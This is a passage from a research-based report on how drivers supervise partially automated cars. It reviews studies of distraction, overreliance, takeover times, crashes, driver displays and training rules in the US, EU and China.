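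Ebel and colleagues included only moments when a driver was already using the screen, so their data can't show how long drivers looked away from the road in total. They also dropped every sequence in which the automation level changed, including those where the driver braked or accelerated to override the system. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes the occasions when a driver looked up and had to act.

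Other naturalistic studies, as Ebel and colleagues summarise them, mostly point the same way:

- Gaspar and Carney (2019) found longer single glances away from the road with partial automation on, and a longer maximum total time with eyes off the road.
- Noble and colleagues (2021) found longer and more frequent glances away, but no significant change in the average length of off-road glances or in drivers' willingness to take on other tasks.
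- Morando and colleagues (2021) studied glances around the moments when drivers of Teslas on motorways switched Autopilot off. The average glance was 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot than in manual driving, and the share of glances over two seconds rose by 425%, to more than five times its manual level. The difference was largest for glances downwards and towards the centre screen.

Long glances could still be uncommon after a 425% increase if they were very rare to begin with. Even so, Morando's result resembles the Mercedes one, because in both the average changed little while the longest glances changed a lot.

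### Eight weeks of commuting

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), funded by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, dealt better with the problem of drivers choosing when to switch on the automation. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, they told participants to leave it off on one randomly chosen day each week. They recruited 30 people in Utah who had a regular motorway commute and had never used partial automation. Each took home one of five cars for six to eight weeks: a Tesla Model 3 or Model S, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 or a Nissan Rogue, all from 2017 or 2018.

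This let the team compare automated driving with two kinds of manual driving. Sometimes drivers had automation but chose to drive manually, perhaps because of rain or heavy traffic. On days without automation, they steered through the easy stretches too. If automation itself causes distraction, people should be more distracted with it on than on the same commute on a day without it.

Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, and over the weeks they did more things unrelated to driving. But the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on, so Strayer and colleagues concluded that overreliance may not be the direct cause. Drivers might have been getting used to the car or forgetting the camera. The Volvo figures partly fit this reading, because distraction in manual driving also rose in groups A and C.

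Other results from the same study are less reassuring. The cars issued more warnings as drivers gained experience, which the team took as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. In surveys, participants said they did more unrelated things with the automation on and grew more comfortable letting their minds wander. They also took a buzzer test of attention, much like the one in the 2020 road study, before and after the weeks at home. At first, they seemed to give the road slightly more attention with automation than without. By the end, attention under automation had dropped on a straight, busy interstate but not on a winding mountain road. Recordings of brain activity showed neither effect.

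Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest effect of automation on distraction, and the coders watched only a sample of days. But this is the only study here with a random control, so its result is a reason to be cautious about blaming automation for every increase in distraction over time. The result is consistent with the finding that glances are longer, because a driver can pick up the phone as often as before and look at it for longer each time.

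### What an uneventful mile teaches

Each mile without an error is some evidence that watching the road was unnecessary, and a driver can reasonably take it into account.

Suppose a new owner thinks it equally likely that the car makes a serious error every 200 miles or every 20,000 miles on average. If errors come at random, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−n/200) for the worse system and e^(−n/20,000) for the better one. After *n* miles without an error, the owner should believe in the better system with probability:

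P = e^(−n/20,000) / [e^(−n/20,000) + e^(−n/200)]

At 600 miles this comes to 95%. A commuter who drives 60 miles a day gets there in two working weeks. (The error rates are invented, but any similar pair leads to the same kind of confidence.)

An owner counts only the errors he notices. If he was looking at the screen while the car drifted over a line and back, he counts that mile as uneventful. The system therefore seems better to him when he watches it less.

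Looking away also almost never has consequences. The worse system makes one error every 200 miles, which takes about 10,300 seconds to drive at 70 mph. Suppose the driver has five seconds to correct each error. A five-second glance away at a random moment would overlap with that window about once in a thousand times. A driver who takes one such glance per mile will be looking away during one of these windows about ten times in 10,000 miles, but by then the habit is well established.

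Overreliance, which researchers also call automation complacency, means monitoring the automation less than its real limits require. It differs from trust because a person can think highly of a system and still watch it, as participants in the AAA Foundation study said they did. It also differs from the decline in attention during a single drive because it can build up over months and be present in the first minute of a trip.

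Better systems may therefore be harder to supervise. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* describes research in highly automated cockpits in which monitoring became harder as the automation became more dependable. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* quotes Elon Musk as saying that serious accidents with Autopilot almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. His remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because experienced users probably do most of the driving on Autopilot.

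### Drift and misuse

Some overreliance develops gradually, without the driver deciding on it. A driver whose glances at the map grow from 1.2 to 1.5 seconds probably hasn't noticed the change. Other drivers knowingly break the rules by switching on the automation so that they can answer messages, or by using it on a road where the manual says not to.

Some experienced users do seem to make that choice. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* cites several studies in which drivers familiar with partial automation often used it to help them do other things. This matters for prevention because a reminder may be enough for a driver whose attention has drifted, but a driver who has chosen to text will treat it as a nuisance.

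Video often doesn't show whether a driver planned a distraction or drifted into it, because a hand reaching for a phone looks the same either way. The order of events would help, since a driver who switches the automation on and picks up the phone five seconds later has probably planned it, whereas one who starts glancing at it after 40 quiet minutes may have drifted. The totals in most of these studies don't preserve that order. Group C's high distraction from the first fortnight looks more like a choice than a gradual change, but training that stressed the system's benefits could also have encouraged it.

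### The case that drivers stay vigilant

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019), which used cameras in Teslas to examine what drivers did when something went wrong, rather than where they looked. The researchers found 8,729 "tricky situations" among 18,928 disengagements, the moments when Autopilot was switched off. Several people judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. They concluded that the driver had done so in every case.

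Functional vigilance, as The Drive explains, measures both the ability to detect critical signals and the ability to judge when and where to drive manually and when to let the automation do it. A good reason to measure this is that longer glances need not lead to more missed errors if drivers look away only when it is safe and look back in time. For example, a three-second glance at the map on an empty, straight road may be harmless, but it still counts against the driver in a study of glances.

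A reader's summary of the paper in Slashdot's *MIT Study* has a slightly lower count of 8,682 tricky situations. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of them and responded promptly once it had developed in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other". The cars had covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, so a tricky situation arose about every 13 Autopilot miles.

That frequency may explain the result. According to the same summary, Fridman and his colleagues suggested that drivers learn the system's limits by using it, and that tricky situations come up often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. A driver who gets a reminder every 13 miles has less chance to relax than one who goes 600 miles without any. If so, drivers could become less vigilant as the system improves. Fewer than a quarter of the cars in the study had even the second generation of Tesla's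 Autopilot hardware, and Tesla was introducing the third when the study came out.

The most serious objection is that the study found its cases by looking at disengagements, so it mostly captured situations in which somebody had switched Autopilot off. If a driver was reading a message while the car cut too close to a lorry, and nobody was harmed, there was no disengagement and the study missed the error. A missed error would normally get into the data only if the system switched itself off or the car crashed, and there were no crashes. The study therefore shows that drivers intervened in time when they did intervene, but not how often they should have intervened and didn't.

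Even if every miss had been visible, finding none in 8,729 tricky situations would not rule out a true rate as high as about 1 in 2,900, by a standard rule for such cases. With one tricky situation every 13 miles, that rate would mean a miss about every 37,000 miles, or some 27,000 misses in a billion miles of driving.

Other objections concern the participants. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article in The Drive, notes that the researchers recruited owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, some of them popular with Tesla fans and investors. Such people might drive more carefully than usual when filmed. Participants who borrowed a car from MIT had their driving and criminal records checked and received more training than a normal buyer. The paper itself warns that its drivers were technically minded, that it included no teenagers, and that problems might appear over longer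 periods. Niedermeyer also notes the lack of peer review. He is not a neutral critic, and says that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter.

Someone who said he was one of the drivers answered questions on Slashdot. He had seen a flyer at a Tesla service centre, and thought he remembered the cameras about 1% of the time. He had also learned that Autopilot performed badly at the crest of a hill, which is the sort of learning Fridman and his colleagues had in mind.

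The evidence still supports a narrower finding. A group of keen owners, using a system that needed help every few miles, knew many of its weaknesses and dealt with them in good time thousands of times. This is evidence against the claim that people simply cannot supervise partial automation.

It is much less clear how far this applies to cars on sale in 2026. Hardly anyone in the studies above drove with a hands-free system, and none of the studies looked at a system that handles city streets. Tesla's *Article 39* gives the company's figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but these measure how the supervised car performs, including its emergency braking, and not where the driver was looking.

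### Four crashes

Crash investigations look at the cases in which supervision failed. Before the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB had investigated four crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, and it named overreliance on the automation in all four:

- **Williston, Florida, May 2016.** A Model S drove into a lorry that was turning across its path, and the car's driver died. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for inattention due to overreliance. It also faulted Tesla, as The Drive recounts, for not restricting where Autopilot would work and for having no adequate way to monitor the driver.
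- **Culver City, California, January 2018.** A Model S hit a fire engine parked in its lane, after the vehicle in front had moved out of the way. Nobody was hurt.
- **Mountain View, California, March 2018.** A Model X left its lane where a left-hand exit splits from the carpool lane and struck the end of a barrier, killing the driver. He had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. He had corrected the same mistake by the car at that spot on earlier trips.
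- **Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019.** A Model 3 drove under a lorry that was crossing the road, and its driver died. He had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds earlier.

The Mountain View driver knew about the error, so learning a system's limits isn't always enough to prevent a crash. The Delray Beach driver had the system on for only ten seconds, too short a time for his attention to fade from long monitoring. If he was relying on the car too much, he had formed that habit before he turned the system on.

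Reagan said in 2020 that investigators had named driver inattention as a major factor in every fatal crash with partial automation that IIHS had seen (Fleet Management Weekly, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, 2020). This is partly to be expected, because an attentive driver is more likely to prevent the crash, leaving nothing to investigate. The four cases show how overreliance can kill, but not how often it does or how many crashes the automation prevented.

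### Crash rates

In 2024, IIHS studied that question using crash and insurance records for BMW and Nissan cars from model years 2013 to 2019. Cars with crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking had better records than cars without them, but adding partial automation brought no convincing further improvement.

This counts against the claim that partial automation makes driving much safer, at least with those systems. But the cars are old, and any effect is hard to see because the comparison was between cars with and without the feature, whether or not it was on when they crashed. In the Volvo trial, drivers had Pilot Assist on for about 23% of their motorway time, and motorways account for roughly a third of the miles that Americans drive. If other owners are similar, partial automation is in use for about 8% of driving. A system that halved crashes while it was on would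 lower a car's overall crash rate by only about 4%, and one that doubled them would raise it by about 8%.

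## Noticing a system error and taking over in time

A driver who is alert and looking at the road can still hit the stalled van. After seeing it, the driver must realise that the car is not going to brake, decide what to do, and do it. Realising that the car won't brake is the only one of these steps that isn't part of ordinary driving, where only the driver can brake and seeing the van is reason enough to act.

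A partially automated car usually brakes for a van ahead, but the driver doesn't know whether its sensors have detected the van this time, and so has to predict what the car will do. Canellas and Haga compare this to working in a pair where only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may stop at some point without notice, and you must then finish the job immediately and take the blame if it fails.

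When the system fails to brake for a hazard, the only sign is that the car doesn't slow down. This looks the same as the seconds before a working system starts to brake, so a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake loses much of the available distance before they can tell that the system has failed.

### The time budget at 70 mph

At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), a car braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²), about the most that good tyres on a dry road allow, stops in v²/2a, or 50 metres. On a wet road it might manage half that deceleration and need 100 metres. The distance that the car covers before the braking starts comes on top:

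| Time to notice and react | Distance before braking | Total, dry road (1 g) | Total, wet road (0.5 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 47 m | 97 m | 147 m |
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 144 m | 194 m |

Suppose the road is dry and the van is 120 metres away. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds stops with 23 metres to spare, while a driver who needs 3 seconds hits the van at about 48 mph.

Both reaction times are realistic. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, cite a German review of 160 sources on reaction times in manual driving. It put braking reactions at about 0.7 seconds when drivers expect to have to brake and at 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when the event surprises them. They also cite an experiment in which partial automation did not respond to a braking car ahead, and drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to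 brake than in manual driving. Adding the two upper figures gives three seconds. (Another study they cite found that drivers who knew the system's limits from experience could brake about as quickly as in manual driving.)

The later a car normally brakes, the less time its driver has to notice that it has failed to brake and take over. A car that usually slows gently, at 0.3 g, has to start braking about 166 metres before a stationary van. A driver who knows this can wait one second past that point, take another 1.5 seconds to react, and still have 88 metres in which to stop. If the car usually brakes late and hard, at 0.6 g, it starts at 83 metres. The same delay then leaves five metres for braking, and the driver hits the van at about 66 mph.

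### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

A Volvo experiment came close to isolating the driver's belief about what the car would do. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, supervised a 2016 XC90 on a Swedish test track. Special software steered the car and kept its distance from the vehicle in front almost perfectly, at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a car-shaped balloon or a full garbage bag.

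For the first 30 participants, who had received only brief instructions, the car braked by itself. One of them was asleep at the time, and only one steered before the automatic braking began. For the other 76, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. These drivers had received reminders whenever they looked away for too long, and 60 of them had also taken a half-hour class on the system's limits. The class included a video in which the system fails to detect an obstacle and the driver has to brake or steer around it. Twenty-one of the 76 crashed:

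| Preparation | Hands on the wheel required? | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Written manual | No | 5 of 16 |
| Class on the system's limits | No | 7 of 30 |
| Class on the system's limits | Yes | 9 of 30 |

Seven of the nine who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel leading up to it. The differences between the groups are small enough to be chance, so the table doesn't show that holding the wheel makes things worse, but there is no sign in it that holding the wheel helps.

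In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time each driver's actions. All but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. The obstacle had also been visible earlier, about 11 seconds away, before the vehicle in front hid it again.

Drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the obstacle typically showed surprise 7.6 seconds before reaching it, about the same as the 7.3 seconds for those who reported low trust. But the high-trust drivers started steering only 1.1 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none braked.

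Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what drivers expect to see. As a car approaches the van, the van's image grows in the driver's eye, which is called looming. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects some looming before it does, and so doesn't treat it as a sign of trouble. Waiting for stronger looming leaves the driver less distance in which to react. Looming speeds up with the inverse square of the distance, so it is 16 times as fast at 50 metres as at 200. If a driver acts when looming reaches some threshold, and trust in the car raises that threshold fourfold, the driver acts at half the distance.

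The trust ratings need some caution because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag without steering has a good reason to say they trusted the car. The test was also artificial, with a backup driver in the back seat and no other traffic. Some participants said afterwards that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Victor and colleagues did not test a group driving manually, so nobody knows how many people would have hit the obstacle without the automation. The 28% therefore can't be used to estimate how often drivers crash on real roads. But training, reminders and a hands-on rule together were not enough to make every driver act.

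### When the car drifts

A steering error can take longer to notice than a failure to brake. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), people supervised a simulated car on a bend with an 80-metre radius. At some point in each 15-second trial, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little and drifted towards the edge of the road. People took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In some trials they also had to listen to a stream of letters and count certain ones.

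People took longer to respond to smaller steering errors, and their response times varied more. A gentle drift leaves drivers more time, but they lose some of it because the drift is harder to notice. Mole and colleagues built a statistical model from these responses, and it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. They argue that averages are a poor guide to safety, because a typical driver may recover comfortably while the slowest leave the road.

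Every trial contained an error, so the participants knew one was coming. They probably reacted faster than an owner who has seen no error for a month would.

Paula and colleagues studied a steering error that occurs in real cars. On a winding country road, they found that a Volkswagen with Travel Assist and a Tesla with Autopilot could cross the centre line in tight bends, because these systems are allowed a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s². At 50 mph, that isn't enough to follow a flat bend with a radius below about 167 metres. When they reproduced the error in a simulator, none of the 32 drivers stayed in the lane. Steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with an expected 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in manual driving, partly because people first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

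Drivers may also respond later to a hazard even when they look at it just as soon. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared the two by day and after dark. Drivers responded significantly later with automation on and had less time left before a collision. Automation made little difference to when they first looked at the hazards, apart from one result that may be due to chance. This agrees with the Volvo timings, in which high-trust and low-trust drivers noticed something at about the same moment.

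### When the car gives a warning

Most research on takeovers deals with cars that ask the driver to take control. Drivers then know that the car won't cope and don't have to wait to find out. According to the research that Mole and colleagues review, drivers respond faster when the situation is more urgent and generally more slowly when they are busy with another task, although a task that only involves listening makes little difference.

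These results don't apply to silent failures. Warning studies measure takeover time from an alert that every driver is meant to notice. In a silent failure, the driver must first notice that something is wrong, which may take longer than the takeover itself.

Some warnings do little to help drivers take over in time. Mole and colleagues point out that a purely visual alert is useless to a driver who isn't looking at it. In the road tests by Paula and colleagues, the car had already crossed the centre line when a message told the driver to take over the steering immediately.

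Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning in the Volvo test would have made drivers respond earlier, but they did not test this. A car also cannot warn about a van it has failed to detect, and if it detects the van well enough to warn the driver, it can usually brake. Warnings are more promising when the car can predict that it will reach a limit, such as a bend that requires sharper steering than the system is permitted to apply.

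### Displays that show what the car has detected

Another way to help is to continuously show the driver what the car has detected and its planned path. The driver could then notice that the van is missing from the display while it is still far ahead, rather than only when the car fails to brake.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a motion simulator in Guangzhou. One group saw coloured boxes projected onto the view ahead, around every object the car had detected. A second saw the car's planned path projected as a green line, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half the drivers in each group drove by day and half at night.

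Each driver faced six silent failures on a city route. In each one, the car missed a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, so the box was missing, the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both. The hazard or a clue to it was visible for 8 to 15 seconds beforehand. Drivers could respond by braking or steering.

Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%. The displays had no significant direct effect on this, but darkness and hidden hazards both made a takeover considerably less likely. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. That leaves enough distance to stop from 30 mph on a dry road, but stopping from 70 mph takes at least the distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at that speed.

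Wang and colleagues infer that the boxes improved takeovers indirectly, by improving situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what was around them and what was about to happen. People who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness higher, and people with higher ratings took over more often and earlier.

This inference is shaky because the drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian will naturally report having been aware of the situation, so the takeover may have raised the rating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The paper also contradicts itself on whether awareness was lower at night than by day, as its statistical results show, or higher, as its discussion states.

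Other evidence indicates that drivers judge their own awareness poorly. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a study in which people using automated driving rated their awareness higher than manual drivers did, but travelled further before reacting to hazards.

The effect on trust is a possible drawback. Drivers who saw the planned path or both displays trusted the car more than those with no display, even though the car kept failing to see pedestrians. In the Volvo experiment, all the drivers who crashed had trusted the car.

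These displays may still help drivers. Only 12 people used each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which projecting the planned path did improve takeovers. The boxes probably have an inherent weakness, because a missing box is hard to notice among several others. A green line running through a pedestrian is easier to spot, but only if the driver is checking the line.

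### Overriding a car that was right

If drivers took over at the first doubt to avoid the danger of waiting, they would usually override a car that was about to do the right thing. In signal detection theory, this is a false alarm. It usually leads to little more than a touch on the brake, but needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a needless swerve can put the car into oncoming traffic.

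Six of the 30 drivers in the first Volvo experiment intervened wrongly in this way. The car was going to stop by itself, but they steered away from the balloon, five of them after the car had started braking. This did no harm on the empty test track. Two of the six didn't know afterwards that they had steered.

Some interventions are accidental. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews from 2024 with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. One found it hard to turn the wheel slightly, to prove that their hands were on it, without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Another said that a jerk of the wheel against the driver's hands was enough to switch the system off. If the driver doesn't notice that the system is off, nobody may be steering.

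Phantom braking, where a car brakes unnecessarily, is difficult for a different reason. The driver can cancel it by pressing the accelerator, which is the opposite of what people normally do in an emergency. Paula and colleagues tested this in their simulator with the same 32 drivers, half of whom had received an explanation like those in real owner's manuals. Twenty-five failed to override the braking. Hesitating is reasonable, since the car may have detected something the driver hasn't seen, in which case accelerating would be a serious mistake.

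A fair test of supervision therefore has to include hazards that the car handles correctly. In the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), an automated car on a two-lane road overtakes other vehicles and two motorcyclists, but its planned path would hit only one of the two. A driver who takes over for both is reacting to motorcyclists in general and hasn't recognised the error.

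### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Suppose a cautious driver steps in needlessly in 5% of the situations that the car would have handled. If the car fails in one situation out of 1,000, the driver makes about 50 needless interventions for every real error. If it fails in one out of 10,000, the driver makes about 500. These numbers, like those below, are invented. Touching the brake needlessly 500 times may be worthwhile if it avoids a crash at 70 mph. But the driver experiences these interventions one at a time, and after each one it seems that waiting would have been fine. An employer can tell safety drivers to take over anyway, but owners decide for themselves whether to do so.

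Drivers also get less practice when errors are rare. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year with the system on would meet ten serious errors if they occurred every 1,000 miles, and one if they occurred every 10,000. Practice with one kind of error may not help with another. The 16 drivers with the written manual first had their car drift into the next lane, and six of them did not correct it. When they reached the garbage bag fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 still hit it.

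Making a system ten times as reliable gains nothing, as the earlier example showed, if drivers come to miss ten times the share of its errors. The table adds two cases to that example, the miss rate of the Volvo test and a driver who misses everything:

| Serious errors | Errors per million miles | Share that drivers miss | Uncaught per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
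| One per 10,000 miles | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| One per 10,000 miles | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| One per 10,000 miles | 100 | 28% | 28 |
| One per 100,000 miles | 10 | 100% | 10 |

If drivers missed errors at the rate seen in the Volvo test, nearly three times as many would go uncaught as with the less reliable system and its attentive driver. The last row shows that once serious errors are as rare as one per 100,000 miles, even a driver who misses all of them does no worse than the attentive driver of the first system. The risk is greatest between these two levels of reliability, where the car works well enough that people stop checking it but still makes serious errors too often to go unchecked.

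To know which row describes a car on sale today, researchers would have to measure its error rate and miss rate, then measure both again after an update had made its errors rarer. Counting takeovers would not be enough, because the count has the same gap as the MIT study of Autopilot and also includes needless takeovers. Reviewers would need recordings of ordinary driving, including stretches where the driver did nothing, and would have to judge the car's behavior independently of the driver's response. For each takeover, they would have to simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

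If the system makes one serious error per 10,000 miles, it would take about a million miles of driving, or 100 errors, to tell a 1% miss rate (one missed error) from a 10% one (ten). Thirty volunteers, each driving 10,000 miles a year with the system on, would need more than three years to cover that distance. A manufacturer with 100,000 cars driven at the same rate would log that many miles in less than a day.

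## What car owners know and are taught

A driver who knows that the car may ignore a stalled van has a reason to brake early. Many owners won't learn this from experience alone, because a serious error may occur only once in thousands of miles. At the end of 2026, the United States, the European Union and China do not require owners to take training before they use partial automation. China's training requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

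### What the law requires

In the United States, a driver needs only an ordinary driving licence to use a Level 2 system. Federal regulators deal with the car and the states license the driver, but neither checks whether the driver can supervise the system. California requires manufacturers and dealers to give new-car buyers a separate notice that names any partial automation feature and describes its functions and limits, but nobody has to check that buyers have read it.

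European law also regulates the information given to drivers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule under which EU states approve many of these systems, requires manufacturers to provide free material in addition to the manual, in language a non-technical reader can follow. It must cover the driver's responsibilities, the system's limits, the meaning of its messages and how to override it. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what the system can do. But the regulation sets no requirements for drivers, and its introduction states that neither the rule nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material. An EU directive of 2025 adds driver assistance systems to what learner drivers must know, but member states have several years to apply it, and it won't apply to people who already have a licence.

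China's new standard goes further by requiring users to read the instructions and complete training before they use the system, according to 太原新闻网's *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (2026), an article from the overseas edition of People's Daily. Users must also confirm periodically that they have read and understood the instructions. The draft was stricter, calling for confirmation after every start of the car that the driver had completed training, as Ge (2025) reported in *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*. A check at every start could catch untrained drivers whom a lesson at the dealership would miss, such as a spouse, a borrower or a second-hand buyer.

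The rule will take time to reach everyone. The draft applied to newly approved vehicle types from January 2027 and gave models already approved until January 2028, according to SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new Chinese passenger cars have such systems. With so many drivers to train, the training will probably happen on a screen, and its value will depend on whether drivers have to show any understanding or can simply press "confirm".

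### What owners get in practice

Most owners learn from some mixture of the manual, a handover at the dealership, messages on the car's screen and trial and error. In 2018 the AAA Foundation published a survey by University of Iowa researchers of people who had recently bought cars with driver assistance features. Only about half of those who had bought from a dealer remembered an offer of training. Nearly 90% of the people who did get an offer took it, so lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. (The survey covered driver assistance in general, including simpler features such as blind-spot warnings.)

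Even an owner who reads the whole manual may not learn all of the system's limits. Ford's manual, as described earlier, leaves out the Mach-E's 65 mph limit.

Trial and error has a different weakness, which is that drivers learn only about the errors they encounter. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022), in *Longer-Term Exposure vs Training*, followed drivers through their first six months with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but does not steer. Their understanding improved, but not to the level of people who had received thorough training. Some of them remained confident about things they had got wrong.

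Regular use doesn't necessarily correct the belief that a partially automated car can drive itself. When IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation in 2022, 53% of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The survey measured how comfortable drivers felt, so some of them may still watch the road closely. The brands could differ because of the systems themselves, how the companies sell them, or who buys the cars.

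### How a wrong mental model leads to a missed error

A driver's mental model is their understanding of what the system can and cannot do. If that understanding leaves out a type of failure, the driver doesn't look out for it and is slow to believe it when it happens.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the delay. The driver's odds that the car has failed equal the odds they gave beforehand, multiplied by how much likelier what they now see is under a failure than under normal operation. Suppose one driver thinks the car misses one stationary vehicle in 100, and another thinks it misses one in a million. To reach even odds, the first needs evidence about 100 times likelier under a failure, and the second needs evidence about a million times likelier. If the strength of the evidence doubles every tenth of a second after the car should have started braking, the first driver reaches even odds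 in about 0.7 seconds and the second in about 2.0. At 70 mph, the car travels 42 metres between those two times.

A driver who is certain that the car never misses a stationary vehicle started with odds of zero, and no amount of evidence will raise them. (The figures are invented, and nobody calculates like this at the wheel. But the pattern resembles the late steering of the high-trust drivers in the Volvo experiment.)

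City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025 that fits this pattern. A Changan Qiyuan A07 with its driver assistance on failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane, and a family of three died. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators blamed overreliance and distraction. A wrong mental model may explain either, since a driver who believes the car will stop for a lorry sees less harm in looking away, but their finding does not establish what this driver believed.

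In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, a 2020 study for the AAA Foundation, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues gave some people a good understanding of adaptive cruise control and others a poor one. They then put both groups in a simulator with situations at the edge of the system's abilities. Drivers with the better understanding generally responded faster. This is fairly direct evidence that knowledge matters when a system controls the car's speed, but these drivers were still steering, so they had more to do than a Level 2 driver.

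### Names and first impressions

Owners form a first idea of what a system can do before they read any manual, partly from its name. In IIHS's *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the manufacturers. Forty-eight percent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with at most 3% for each of the others.

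Another of the names, Super Cruise, belonged to the only one of the five systems whose maker then allowed hands-free driving. The name that most encouraged people to take their hands off the wheel was therefore used for a system that required hands-on driving. However, most respondents had never used these systems, and owners have sources of information besides the name.

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), a study for the AAA Foundation, came closer to an owner's situation. Its 90 participants were introduced to the same system under one of two invented names. One group heard about "AutonoDrive" in an introduction that emphasized its abilities and convenience. The other heard about "DriveAssist" in an introduction that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive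 group overestimated the system's abilities, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Buyers also usually encounter a name and an introduction together, but because the experiment changed both at once, it can't separate their effects.

It is less clear whether a cautious introduction improves supervision. In the Boston trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, the two groups that heard about the system's limits were at first far less distracted than the group that heard about its benefits, but much of that gap had closed by the second fortnight. The evidence is weak because the figures are based on so little driving, but it suggests that the effect of a warning may wear off within weeks.

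Chinese regulators have moved to restrict product claims without waiting for better data. China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* reports that the draft standard aimed to curb terms such as "zero takeover", which could make drivers less vigilant. Companies had also advertised "L2.9" systems, although SAE's scale has no such level. 车德钢's self-published column *脱手五秒就报警* (2026) reports that manufacturers have since renamed their products, with Xiaomi replacing a term for "intelligent driving" with one for "assisted driving" and Tesla removing the abbreviation FSD from its Chinese website. Owners who bought cars under the old names may still believe what those names implied.

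### Tests of training

A short lesson can teach people to read the car's display. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, after briefly explaining the instrument panel symbols to half of them. Most people who didn't get the explanation struggled to tell when the automatic steering had become inactive. Many of those who did could tell, though they often couldn't explain why it was inactive. Most people in both groups had trouble understanding what was happening when the car had not yet detected a vehicle ahead, which they would need to understand in the case of the stalled van.

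Drivers who know a system's limits in general may still be unable to apply them to the road ahead. In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) told some drivers what a partially automated car could and couldn't handle, then had them decide in a simulator whether to take over in particular situations. The information did not reliably help them decide correctly. A manual might, for example, list "complex junctions" as a limit but leave the driver to judge which junctions are complex.

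Two earlier experiments also give no reason to expect instruction alone to make drivers act when they need to, though both were too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the Volvo test, 27% of the drivers who had taken the class on the system's limits still hit the obstacle, compared with 31% of those who had only the written manual. In the simulator test of phantom braking, the total number of failures implies that at least nine of the 16 drivers who had read an explanation beforehand did not override the car.

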